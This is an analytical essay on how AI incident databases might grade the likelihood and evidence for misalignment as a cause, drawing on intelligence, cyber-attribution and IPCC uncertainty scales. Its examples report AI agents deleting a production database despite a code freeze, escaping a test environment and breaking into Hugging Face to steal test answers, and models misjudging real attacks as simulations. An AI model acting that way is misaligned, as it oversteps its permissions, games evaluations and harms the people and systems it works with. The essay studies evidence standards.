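Suppose the editor in the screenshot case expects to obtain the session log. There may be a 60% chance that it shows the agent rereading the instruction just before the deletion, which would raise the probability of misalignment to 95%, and a 40% chance that it shows a software fault had removed the instruction from the agent's input, which would lower the probability to 20%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%, the editor's present estimate. In the fully investigated case, another batch of re-runs might move the estimate to 55% or 45% with equal chances, which averages to 50%.

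The log would therefore change the first grade a lot, though the editor can't predict in which direction, and confidence should rise either way. More re-runs would barely change the second grade. An editor who has time to request records from only one developer should choose the one in the screenshot case, although a list sorted by likelihood would not show why.

The British guidance defines analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the foundations of a judgement. A judgement about a past cause can have stable foundations that are not sound. For example, if the developer has deleted the session log under its retention rules, a 65% estimate that misalignment caused the incident may never change, even though it depends on a few selected screenshots. Confidence should stay low in that case, and the report should note that the log is unobtainable. Otherwise, readers could mistake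 a lack of new evidence for strong evidence.

An editor also cannot combine the likelihood and confidence grades freely. The National Intelligence University gives "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as an example of a nonsensical pairing. A probability above 95% implies that the evidence nearly rules out the alternatives, which weak evidence cannot do. An editor who enters "almost certain misalignment, low confidence" has probably overstated the likelihood or underrated the evidence.

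### What readers take the words to mean

Wark's survey, published with Kent's essay as *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. This disagreement already suggested that definitions would be necessary.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the directive's numbers help readers interpret its probability words. The researchers recruited 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two statements. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four formats: the words alone, the words with a link to the table of ranges, the words with a range that appeared when the reader pointed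 at them, or the words with a range in brackets beside them. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's writers meant.

The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the directive's, divided by the total span of the two. For example, the directive defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. A participant who took it to mean 1–15% would score 53%, because the two ranges overlap by 10 points and together span 19. This test is demanding, since a participant who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% scores only 40%, even though that range is entirely inside the directive's 55–80%.

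Agreement with the directive averaged 66% when the range appeared in brackets and 32% when the words appeared alone. No other format improved agreement substantially. One reason may be that people seldom look up definitions. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened a linked table only about one time in eight. If an incident database defines its grades on a separate page, most readers will probably never see the definitions.

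*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, which re-analyzes the same data, cites another experiment with 1,202 online participants and a NATO probability scale. Participants read a hypothetical assessment that used probability words alone, words with numerical ranges, or ranges alone. The two groups that saw ranges agreed with the NATO standard significantly better than the group that saw only words.

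These results concern whether a reader recovers the band the writer meant. They do not settle whether the writer should be more precise than the bands allow. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) addressed that question in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events into coarser categories, including ones based on the terms recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so at least some of the finer distinctions contained information.

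That is good evidence for using numbers in forecasting, but it applies only partly to incident records. The forecasters answered questions that later had clear answers, so they could learn from their mistakes. An editor who grades causes from press stories may never find out which grades were wrong, and there is little reason to assume the editor can tell 62% from 70%.

### Numbers, words, or both

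The British guidance favours words over numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and readers might take a figure such as 55% as more precise than it is. Kent, who counted himself among the "mathematicians", met a broader objection from colleagues he called "poets". One of them told him that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers would miss a carefully defined meaning. Kent deplored this but conceded that it was true.

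The experiments support the poets on that last point, but they favor printing the range beside the word as the remedy. Printing the range also answers most of the worry about false precision, because "likely (55–80%)" is no more exact than "likely" as the directive defines it. The stronger reason for keeping a word is that people will describe the incident in words when they repeat it, and an agreed word limits how much the description can change.

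A drawback of printing the standard range is that the reader cannot tell whether "55–80%" is the editor's considered range or just the definition of "likely". *On measuring agreement* points out that if analysts gave only numbers, a range could express their own uncertainty. An editor with good grounds for a narrower estimate could add it in the notes, for example "likely (55–80%); editor's estimate 60–70%".

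An estimate should also contain only one probability expression. Kent warned against phrases such as "we believe it likely", because "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75% in his vocabulary. Read literally, the phrase means 75% of 75%, or about 56%, but the writer almost certainly meant 75%. "Probably a likely case of misalignment" has the same problem.

### Using forecasting words for a past cause

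These words can express how strongly the evidence supports an explanation of a past event, whose cause is definite even if unknown, although analysts use the scales heavily for forecasts and the phrase that troubled Kent concerned a future attack. Kent gave the example of an airfield in an aerial photograph that a briefing officer called "almost certainly" military. The airfield's function was already fixed, but the officer had to infer it from the parked aircraft and the layout of the buildings, and Kent thought the evidence went about 90% of the way to establishing that it was military. The British guidance explicitly covers events that have occurred, and Defence Intelligence lists explaining past events among the purposes of an assessment.

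A forecast usually has two outcomes, such as an attack coming or not, but an incident may have four candidate causes. Suppose an editor naming the main cause of a database deletion gives misalignment 40%, malfunction 35%, a faulty set-up 15% and misuse 10%. Misalignment is the leading explanation, but the directive's word for 40% is "unlikely", which most readers would take as a dismissal. Kent noticed the same problem and wrote that "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the analyst intends when there is a 30% chance that something important is the case.

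The military photo-interpreters of Kent's day used words better suited to choosing among explanations. They called a building's function "possible" if it was reasonable and more likely than the other functions they had considered, and "probable" if the evidence was strong and the others seemed quite doubtful. Kent objected that these meanings clashed with his own, and they would clash with the directive's too. Comparing explanations is still useful, and a record can do it without borrowing the terms, as in "unlikely (20–45%), but the leading explanation". The directive also requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, so the record should grade malfunction alongside misalignment.

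These figures add up to 100% only because the editor had to choose one main cause. Causes can also combine, so the record has to show whether each percentage is the chance that a cause was the main one or the chance that it contributed.

Another reason to print the range is that the severity of an outcome affects how people interpret a vague probability term, as Wintle and colleagues note. Their published sample statement is a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan will "very likely" get worse, and readers may interpret such terms differently in a sentence about why a machine deleted a company's data. If severity pushes interpretations upwards, readers will take "likely misalignment" to mean a higher probability after a severe incident than after a trivial one with identical evidence.

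An attribution is also harder to check later than a forecast. By the end of 1951, everyone knew whether Yugoslavia had been attacked, but the cause of an AI incident may stay in dispute indefinitely. This limits how well grades can be scored against later findings.

### The trouble with "high confidence"

Likelihood words have agreed percentages, but confidence levels have no comparable standard, and the National Intelligence University describes years of failed attempts to set one. A badly wrong 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, and a 2007 version of Directive 203 required confidence levels but did not define them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put most weight on source quality. Some also considered the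 analyst's assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deliberate deception.

The confusion continued after the 2015 revision. By 2019, agencies were still issuing new guidance on what the levels meant, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default for most assessments. Readers learn almost nothing about a particular case from a default grade. The paper even asks whether the agencies should drop confidence levels altogether.

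One problem is that the same facts affect both grades. A reliable witness makes an explanation more probable and also improves the evidence base. Another problem is that analysts have repeatedly tried to fit both grades onto one scale. One analyst remarked in an internal discussion that colleagues were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales", a criticism that could also be made of the single scores for posts on X. In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried a two-part grade, with percentages for the probability that a judgement was valid and letters for confidence in the source material, but it later discontinued the trial.

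The best answer to the objection is to list the grounds for the grade. British analysts use a standard tool that examines the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then choose high, moderate or low and add a statement explaining what uncertainty remains, where it comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For an AI incident, the grounds might look like this:

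- *Information base:* which logs, prompts, reasoning texts and tool records the editor has seen, and who selected them.
- *Analytical rigour:* whether anybody tested the rival explanations, and whether a second person reached the same grade without seeing the first.
- *Complexity and volatility:* whether several agents or software components were involved, whether the developer is still investigating, and whether the exact model version is still available to test.

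A reader who thinks the editor's "moderate" is too generous can use this list to see why the editor chose it and substitute a different grade. Counting across databases is still a problem, because two editors with identical lists may draw the line between "moderate" and "high" in different places. Shared minimum requirements for each level would reduce that difference. Until those exist, readers should give little weight to an unexplained "high confidence" from any source.

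### Cyber attribution as a precedent

Investigators of computer intrusions face a problem similar to that of incident editors. The break-in has already happened, the attacker is hidden, and the attacker may have planted false clues. Investigators also share their findings in machine-readable records with a field for certainty, usually in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that the standards body OASIS maintains.

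STIX divides an attribution into steps. An analyst can attribute a campaign of attacks to an intrusion set, meaning a body of activity that seems to have a common origin, then the intrusion set to a threat actor, and the threat actor to a named person or organisation. Each link is a separate object and can have its own confidence value, since an analyst may be sure that one group carried out a series of attacks but have little idea who its members are. Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise grade who acted and why separately. STIX is less useful for grading motive, because an attacker's motivation is one property of the threat actor object, which has a single confidence value for everything in it.

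OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines that value as a whole number from 0 to 100 for "the confidence that the creator has in the correctness of their data". If the field is missing, the confidence is unspecified, which is better than treating a blank as zero. Software that displays the number on another scale must use the standard's fixed conversion tables, which cause problems. They cover five scales, including low–medium–high, the US directive's words, and the Admiralty codes, a military system for grading how credible information is. The table below shows the results for several entries.

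| Analyst's entry | Stored value | On the low–medium–high scale | In the directive's words | In Admiralty terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | Low | Very unlikely | Improbable |
| Unlikely | 30 | Medium | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| Roughly even chance | 50 | Medium | Roughly even chance | Possibly true |
| Likely | 70 | High | Likely | Probably true |
| High | 85 | High | Very likely | Confirmed by other sources |

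If an analyst has weak evidence for an explanation and enters "low", another organisation's software may display the entry as "very unlikely". The software would then automatically introduce the same error that a reader could make with the "low" grade for the matplotlib incident. The judgement "likely misalignment, low confidence" has no correct entry. If the analyst stores the likelihood, the number is 70 and some readers will see "high"; if the analyst stores the confidence, the number is 15 and others will see "very unlikely".

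The last row converts "high" to "Confirmed by other sources", which means that independent evidence exists. But one analyst working from one log can enter "high", so the conversion can record corroboration that never happened. A participant on an OASIS mailing list raised this concern in September 2016, asking whether other sources had actually confirmed a grade converted this way, but the published tables still make the conversion.

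STIX also changes the US bands. A probability of 92% is "very likely" under Directive 203 but "almost certain" in STIX, and 57% drops from "likely" to "roughly even chance". In March 2017, the contributor who aligned the scales for the OASIS committee admitted to taking "minor artistic license" with the boundaries to make them fit together.

Organisations do not agree on what the number measures. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs an Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service. The agency's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* scores a piece of information by whether it is confirmed, logical and consistent, which is a judgement about the evidence. Another contributor could follow OASIS's definition and enter a personal estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Both scores would be valid STIX, and software could sort them in one list as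 if they were comparable.

An AI incident database can avoid these errors by storing likelihood and confidence in separate fields, along with the original words and the name and version of the scale. If another database uses different bands, its editors should convert likelihoods only to likelihoods, and leave a field empty when the original record has no value for it.

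## Evidence and agreement in the IPCC's scale

An empty likelihood field can also be deliberate, because the evidence may be too weak to support any probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments, has a written rule that its authors grade the evidence first and, where it is weakest, describe it without giving a probability. US intelligence analysts working under Directive 203, by contrast, may call a judgement "likely" and add that their confidence in it is low.

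### From evidence to a grade

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes how IPCC authors rate evidence and agreement. They first assess the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and rate it "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence support the same conclusion. The authors then rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and a finding's cell affects what the authors may report.

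| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

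A finding in the bottom left cell therefore appears in the report as "limited evidence, low agreement", with an explanation in the chapter. Authors have to use their own judgment in the three cells without a rule, which include the middle one, where many findings presumably fall.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It increases towards the top right of the grid, but no fixed rule converts a cell into a level, so two teams that place a finding in the same cell may give it different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to use "low" and "very low" only for areas of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting those findings. IPCC authors can choose which findings to report, but an incident editor can't follow this advice because they have to enter a cause for every incident, including the many with poor evidence.

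The likelihood terms are a separate scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use three further terms where appropriate: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

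These bands overlap, unlike the intelligence ones. A 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely", and authors who can support a narrower term should use it. If one outcome is "likely", all the alternatives are "unlikely", so only one of several rival main causes can be "likely". A leading explanation can also receive a stronger term than it would on the American scale. In the earlier example of a deletion, misalignment at 40% and malfunction at 35% are both "unlikely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" in IPCC terms.

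### Evidence before probability

The IPCC adopted stricter rules after a public embarrassment over its fourth assessment, published in 2007. In that assessment, each confidence level was defined as a probability of being correct, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance. One chapter rated the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views.

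After the mistake became widely known in early 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's *Climate Change Assessments* (2010) found that authors had reported high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. It recommended that authors give numerical probabilities only when the outcome is well defined and there is sufficient evidence, and that they state the basis for each number.

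Mastrandrea and colleagues took up key elements of these recommendations in November 2010. Under their guidance, nobody should read a confidence level as a probability any more. They also list six situations, from the least to the most that authors might know:

- *The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure.* Authors report evidence and agreement and assign no confidence level.
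- *Only the direction of an effect is known.* They assign confidence if they can.
- *An order of magnitude is known.* They again assign confidence if they can.
- *A range is known.* They give its probability if possible, and otherwise only confidence.
- *The probability of an event or outcome is known.* They give a likelihood, and their confidence should be high or very high.
- *A full probability distribution is known.* They present it, with the same requirement for confidence.

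Many AI incidents fall into the first situation because their causes are poorly known. When an editor has a few screenshots and no log, they should describe the evidence without giving misalignment a probability. They should not use "about as likely as not" either, since Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it for a lack of knowledge. That rule would prevent the ambiguity in CSET's "maybe", which annotators use both for balanced evidence and for hardly any evidence.

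A short calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose two editors see the same screenshots, and the behaviour in them is twice as probable if the agent was misaligned as if it was not. The first editor began by thinking misalignment as probable as not, and the second began at 20%. Multiplying each editor's prior odds by two gives

- first editor: 1 × 2 = 2, or a 67% probability
- second editor: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or a 33% probability

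One editor would record "likely" and the other would be on the border of "unlikely", although they agree about all the evidence. The difference comes entirely from what they believed beforehand, so when the evidence is weak, a published probability mostly reflects the editor's prior beliefs. If the evidence were 100 times as probable under misalignment as without it, they would reach 99% and 96%, and their prior beliefs would hardly matter.

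This is a strong reason to withhold the grade in the earlier screenshot case, where an editor put the probability of misalignment at 65%. An IPCC-style entry would read, "The evidence is limited because the user selected the screenshots and there is no session log. Misalignment and malfunction both remain possible." The editor can still keep the 65% as a working estimate when deciding which developer to ask for records.

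If the database gives no probability, a company deciding whether to keep using an agent still needs one to act on, so its staff will supply their own, perhaps with less knowledge than the editor has. Readers may also mistake a blank for a finding that misalignment played no part. The written description reduces both problems by telling readers what evidence exists and which explanations are open. But it doesn't correct the bias in which incidents get graded. Incidents can be graded when developers release logs but not when they release nothing, so a list containing only graded incidents would make the more open companies look worse.

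The IPCC's rule is less strict than its summary suggests. If either the evidence is robust or agreement is high, authors may give a probability "when possible", and they may omit the confidence level only if it is high or very high. "Likely (medium confidence)" is therefore permitted. The summary's stricter condition seems preferable for incident records, because an editor seldom has the statistical models or repeated observations that might justify a probability despite weaker support.

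### Attribution to several causes

The IPCC's glossary defines attribution as evaluating the relative contributions of several causal factors to a change or event, and assessing confidence in the result. In the sixth assessment (2021), the best estimate is that humans caused about 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Greenhouse gases likely contributed 1.0 to 2.0°C, while other human influences, mainly the fine particles in air pollution, cooled the surface by up to 0.8°C. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by between −0.1 and +0.1°C, and the climate's internal variability changed it by between −0.2 and +0.2°C.

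The finding names each rival explanation and gives an estimate for it, including those that turned out to matter little. An incident record built this way would have to state what the evidence shows about malfunction, misuse and a faulty set-up as well as misalignment, and the strength of the evidence may differ for each. For example, permission records might establish beyond reasonable doubt that an agent had access it never needed, while the only evidence about its aims was a single ambiguous sentence. The record should then list the faulty set-up as a well-supported contributing cause and misalignment as ungraded.

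Influences that worked against the outcome belong there too, as the cooling particles do. If an agent twice asked for permission before deleting anything, those requests are relevant to its disposition even though the deletion went ahead.

Degrees Celsius can be divided among causes more easily than the loss of a database. Climate scientists have a similar difficulty with single heatwaves, and many of them compare how probable the event is with and without a given factor. If P₁ is its probability with the factor present and P₀ its probability without, the fraction of the risk attributable to the factor is

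1 − P₀ / P₁

Suppose investigators re-run a coding agent 100 times from just before a deletion, and it deletes the database in 20 runs. When they state the code freeze more clearly, it does so in 5, so the unclear wording accounts for 1 − 5/20 = 75% of the risk. When they remove its write access, it never does, so the access accounts for 100%. The two fractions add up to 175% because either change alone would have prevented most or all of the deletions. If editors forced the fractions to add up to 100%, they would understate the contribution of at least one cause.

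The comparison works best for causes that investigators can change or remove, such as an instruction or a permission, much as climate modellers can leave human emissions out of a simulation. Investigators cannot remove a suspected disposition from a model and leave the rest unchanged, so they have to estimate misalignment's contribution from less direct evidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise grading a finding separately from the findings it depends on. An editor might write: "If the agent registered the freeze, it acted against a known instruction (high confidence). There is limited evidence on whether it registered the freeze." Anyone who later obtains the log can update the second sentence without changing the first.

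### How people read and apply the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed American volunteers sentences from the 2007 assessment and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers' answers were consistently less extreme than the IPCC's definitions and varied a great deal, partly with their ideology and beliefs about climate change.

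Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) extended the work to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. More than 10,000 people read eight sentences containing IPCC terms, and again they gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean around 70%. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term, the answers came closer to the definitions and people in different countries distinguished the terms better.

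This adds to the case for printing ranges, which Wintle and colleagues' experiment supported for the intelligence terms, and extends it to translated text. The link with prior beliefs may matter even more for incident records. People who already expect AI systems to turn against their users might read "likely misalignment" as near proof, while people who find the idea fanciful might read it as a hedge. The printed "66–100%" limits how far these readings can diverge, whatever readers believe.

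Specialists also have trouble with the scale. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines. Physical scientists knew the guidance note better than the others did and followed it more often. The experts' confidence depended more on how good they thought the evidence was than on agreement. They also assigned wider probability intervals to a likelihood term when it appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". That is a defensible way to read a vague estimate, but it means that "likely" had no fixed meaning even among people who write these reports.

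According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), a main goal of the 2010 revision was consistency across the working groups. Critics found that authors still applied the framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment. *Confident, likely, or both?* analyzes three later special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. It describes the distinctions between the language scales as still unclear and finds that the marked growth in the use of confidence terms had continued. A workshop at the University of East Anglia (UEA) called for new uncertainty protocols that would work across disciplines.

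In a more recent critique, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, argue that the framework is hard to apply and often produces confidence statements based on expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat. They propose basing the statements on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question by a stated method.

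The IPCC has discussed changes but has not yet made any. The seventh assessment cycle began in 2023. In October 2025, members of the panel's executive committee suggested that authors start discussing uncertainty language earlier in the cycle, ideally at their first meetings, according to minutes from the IPCC (2026). Some worried that the working groups might not fully align on it. The following February, the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods still cited the 2010 note as the guidance on confidence. A steering committee wrote the background material, which the panel has not endorsed, and it does not mention a replacement for the note.

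### Agreement without a literature

An incident has no research literature. There may be one transcript, a statement from the company and several articles, and nobody can run a systematic review of them. "Evidence" transfers to this setting fairly well, although "limited" needs more explanation than a single word provides. GRADE, a framework from medical research that the IPCC workshop document describes as complementary to the 2010 note, breaks certainty down into five concerns. For an incident they would be roughly these:

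- *Risk of bias:* did the user or the company choose which parts of the transcript to release?
- *Inconsistency:* do the log and the witnesses contradict each other?
- *Indirectness:* did investigators test this version of the model, or only a similar one?
- *Imprecision:* did they re-run it often enough to distinguish a habit from chance?
- *Publication bias:* did the incident come to light because its oddest details made a good story?

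"Agreement" is harder to interpret because Mastrandrea and colleagues never define it exactly. They also count consistency as part of the evidence, so the same fact could improve both ratings. In climate research, "agreement" generally refers to agreement across the literature. An incident record needs its own definition of agreement, and there are two reasonable candidates.

One kind of agreement is between independent investigators who each have access to the original records and reach a conclusion before seeing the others'. Comparing their conclusions can expose mistakes in the data as well as in the reasoning, particularly if the investigators obtained their records by different routes. Few incidents attract more than one such inquiry. The break-in at Hugging Face did, and the investigators gave differing accounts of the agents' motive. This would rate as low agreement on the cause, regardless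 of how much they agreed about the events.

Agreement can also mean agreement between methods. A single investigator might read the chain of thought, check the tool records to see what the agent could observe, and re-run the model with the prohibition reworded. If all three methods support the same explanation, a mistake in any one of them is less likely to have produced the result. But all three rely on the same transcript, so if somebody removed an earlier instruction from it, they could all support the wrong explanation. Investigators should therefore record which kind of agreement they mean.

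Repetition can look like either evidence or agreement. Suppose a report is three times as likely if misalignment caused the incident as if it did not, and the editor starts with a probability of one in three, or odds of 0.5. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, giving 13.5, or a probability of about 93%. If the second and third reporters copied the first, only the first report counts, and the odds are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or 60%. Most real cases will fall between these two, since reporters may share a source and still do some checking of their own. An editor can look for signs of copying, such as identical quotations, the same error in several places, or citations that all lead back to one person, as they did for the glacier date.

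The Replit deletion shows how the grid applies to a single incident. The customer reported the loss, and Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged it. Each had their own access to the system, and their interests were partly opposed, so their agreement is strong evidence that the deletion happened. Replit also announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This supports the view that a faulty set-up contributed to the deletion, though a company may add a safeguard without having found that its absence caused the harm.

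The apparent agreement about the agent's disposition comes from one source. When asked to account for itself, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and reporters repeated the word. Five articles quoting that reply are still one piece of evidence. The model generated the reply after the event, and an investigator would need to find out, among other things, whether it reflects what happened during the deletion.

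The IPCC's grid would mishandle this last point if an editor applied it mechanically. Nobody in the coverage contradicts the agent's reply, so the editor might enter "limited evidence, high agreement". That is the top left cell, where the rules permit a confidence level or even a probability if possible, and the least-documented incidents would often qualify because only one person had said anything about them. An incident database needs an extra value, "agreement not assessable", for any cause with fewer than two independent lines of evidence. The Replit entry could then read:

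- *Deletion occurred:* medium evidence, high agreement; high confidence.
- *Faulty set-up contributed:* medium evidence, from the company's later change; agreement not assessable.
- *Misaligned disposition:* limited evidence, from the agent's own replies; agreement not assessable; no likelihood given.

Two editors filling in such an entry can also reach false agreement. Because groups tend to become overconfident in a shared view, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts. In an incident database, this practice would preserve a record of any disagreement not shown in the final grade.

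## Grading the source: press accounts, user logs, developer disclosures and outside investigations

Whether evidence counts as "limited" or "robust" depends partly on who supplied it and what they could see. Intelligence services in NATO countries use the Admiralty code, which gives each item a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. The STIX conversion tables use only the credibility number.

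| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, so they are not the lowest grades. An anonymous account posting its first screenshot gets an F, while an account with a history of hoaxes gets an E. Analysts should choose the letter and the number independently, because a source's record doesn't establish whether a particular claim is true.

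In practice, the two grades usually match. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined intelligence reports from US Army field exercises in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968) and found that about 87% of the paired ratings lay on the diagonal, where an A source gets a 1, a B source gets a 2 and so on. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) found that when officers read such pairs, their estimates of whether a report was true depended more on the number than on the letter. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources supply more accurate information, and the 87% does not prove that one grade caused the other. But readers learn very little from a number that nearly always matches the letter.

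The letter grade is hard to assign for AI incidents because most sources appear only once and have no track record. A source's reliability also depends on the question. OpenAI, for example, is an excellent source on which of its models were running on a given day but a weaker one on whether its training caused the incident. An editor should therefore grade a source separately on occurrence, autonomy, contravention and disposition.

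The number has a different weakness. An unconfirmed item earns a 2 if it is logical and fits what analysts already know, so behaviour that nobody has seen before tends to get a poor grade. A report that hundreds of isolated test agents had organised themselves on a message board would have looked improbable in June 2026, but it was true a month later.

### Press accounts and what users publish

A press account can establish that an event took place and that the people involved have confirmed it. It is weaker evidence of the cause, because the reporter usually depends on those same people. In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) covered the break-in at Hugging Face under a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The story cited OpenAI's statement that its models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither remark implies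 that the AI didn't know, and excerpts from the agents' reasoning, published a month later, show that some of them recognised the attack was outside their task. An editor can find the document or witness behind a press account and grade that instead. The article should get its own grade only for what the reporter saw directly, such as a log.

Users are the best source on what they wanted. Only the user knows whether they meant "clean up this project" to include the old backups. But users forget earlier instructions, leave out embarrassing ones, or fail to notice that a setting gave the agent permission. A message or work ticket written before the incident is a strong check on their account.

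A screenshot can show the model's exact words, but it is easy to crop, edit or stage. For instance, a user can ask a model to play a rogue AI and capture only the reply. The study of posts on X normally required a screenshot or shared transcript, which excludes claims with no record of the conversation but not staged exchanges. An editor can ask for the whole conversation, including any messages before those in the screenshot.

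A shared conversation link is harder to fake because the page is on the developer's site and shows the exchange as the service stored it. The user still chooses which conversation to share, and the page may omit custom instructions or facts carried over from earlier chats. An export of the user's account data can fill some of these gaps. The user can delete the page, so the editor should save a copy.

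### Circular reporting

The five articles that quoted the Replit agent's reply are an example of circular reporting, in which one claim looks like several because it reaches an editor by several routes. Articles that all rest on one post deserve the same grade as the post, however many there are. The reporting becomes fully circular if the person who wrote the post then cites the articles as confirmation.

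The first reports on Hugging Face followed this pattern. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* lists CNBC and ABC7 headlines based on the same OpenAI announcement. ABC7's kept the words "OpenAI says", while CNBC's stated the claim as fact. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also stated as fact that the models had broken in to steal the answers to a test. Breached.Company, a security news site, later conceded that most outlets, including itself, had wrongly described a single agent working over one weekend.

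Breached.Company then counted four independent accounts of the incident, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the METR and Redwood investigators, and JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited. These accounts are more independent than the headlines were, but some rely on others. Hugging Face took its description of how the agents escaped OpenAI's test environment from OpenAI, so its account does not independently confirm the escape, although it is a first-hand source on what happened inside Hugging Face's own servers. The METR and Redwood investigators relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details, and OpenAI's analysis drew on the investigators' work.

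An editor can deal with this by noting beside each claim who observed it directly. Only direct observers with separate evidence should count towards a rating of 1 on the Admiralty scale.

### Full logs and the affected party's forensics

A full log with tool calls shows what an agent did and in what order. If the log also includes the user's messages and the documents the agent read, an editor can look for a planted command, which a screenshot of the final reply would not show. But the person supplying the log may have trimmed it, the software may have lost part of it, and an agent with enough access may have altered it. The best check is a second record that neither the supplier nor the agent could change, such as a cloud provider's record of a deletion.

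The affected party often has such a record. Its forensics can establish which commands arrived, what data left and when, but usually reveal little about the prompt or the model that sent the commands. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forensics can also be incomplete. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that its investigators later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding.

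Affected parties also have interests. They may want compensation, or may prefer to blame an unprecedented machine rather than an ordinary lapse in their own security. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. But Hugging Face also disclosed that its security system had recognised signs of the attack and failed to alert the on-call team. Because it published this failure, the company is probably not shaping the rest of its timeline purely to look good.

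### What a developer gains from its explanation

The developer has the prompts, transcripts, model and training history, so it knows more than any outsider. It also decides what to publish, and some explanations are more damaging to it than others. Engineers can repair a faulty test environment in days, whereas a misaligned model may need retraining and casts doubt on products built with the same methods. This can bias the record even if nobody lies, because the company may stop looking once it has reached the less damaging explanation.

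Anthropic initially attributed its cybersecurity incidents to the set-up, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased towards that convenient belief. One reason to give the revised account more weight than the original is that it was less flattering to Anthropic's models.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an admission can matter. Suppose misalignment and a faulty set-up are equally probable at first. The developer blames the set-up in 90% of the cases where the set-up was at fault, but also in 60% of the cases where the model was misaligned. Otherwise it blames the model. The odds of misalignment are then:

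- if the developer blames the set-up: 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, or a 40% probability
- if the developer admits misalignment: 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, or an 80% probability

The self-serving explanation moves the estimate by 10 percentage points and the admission moves it by 30.

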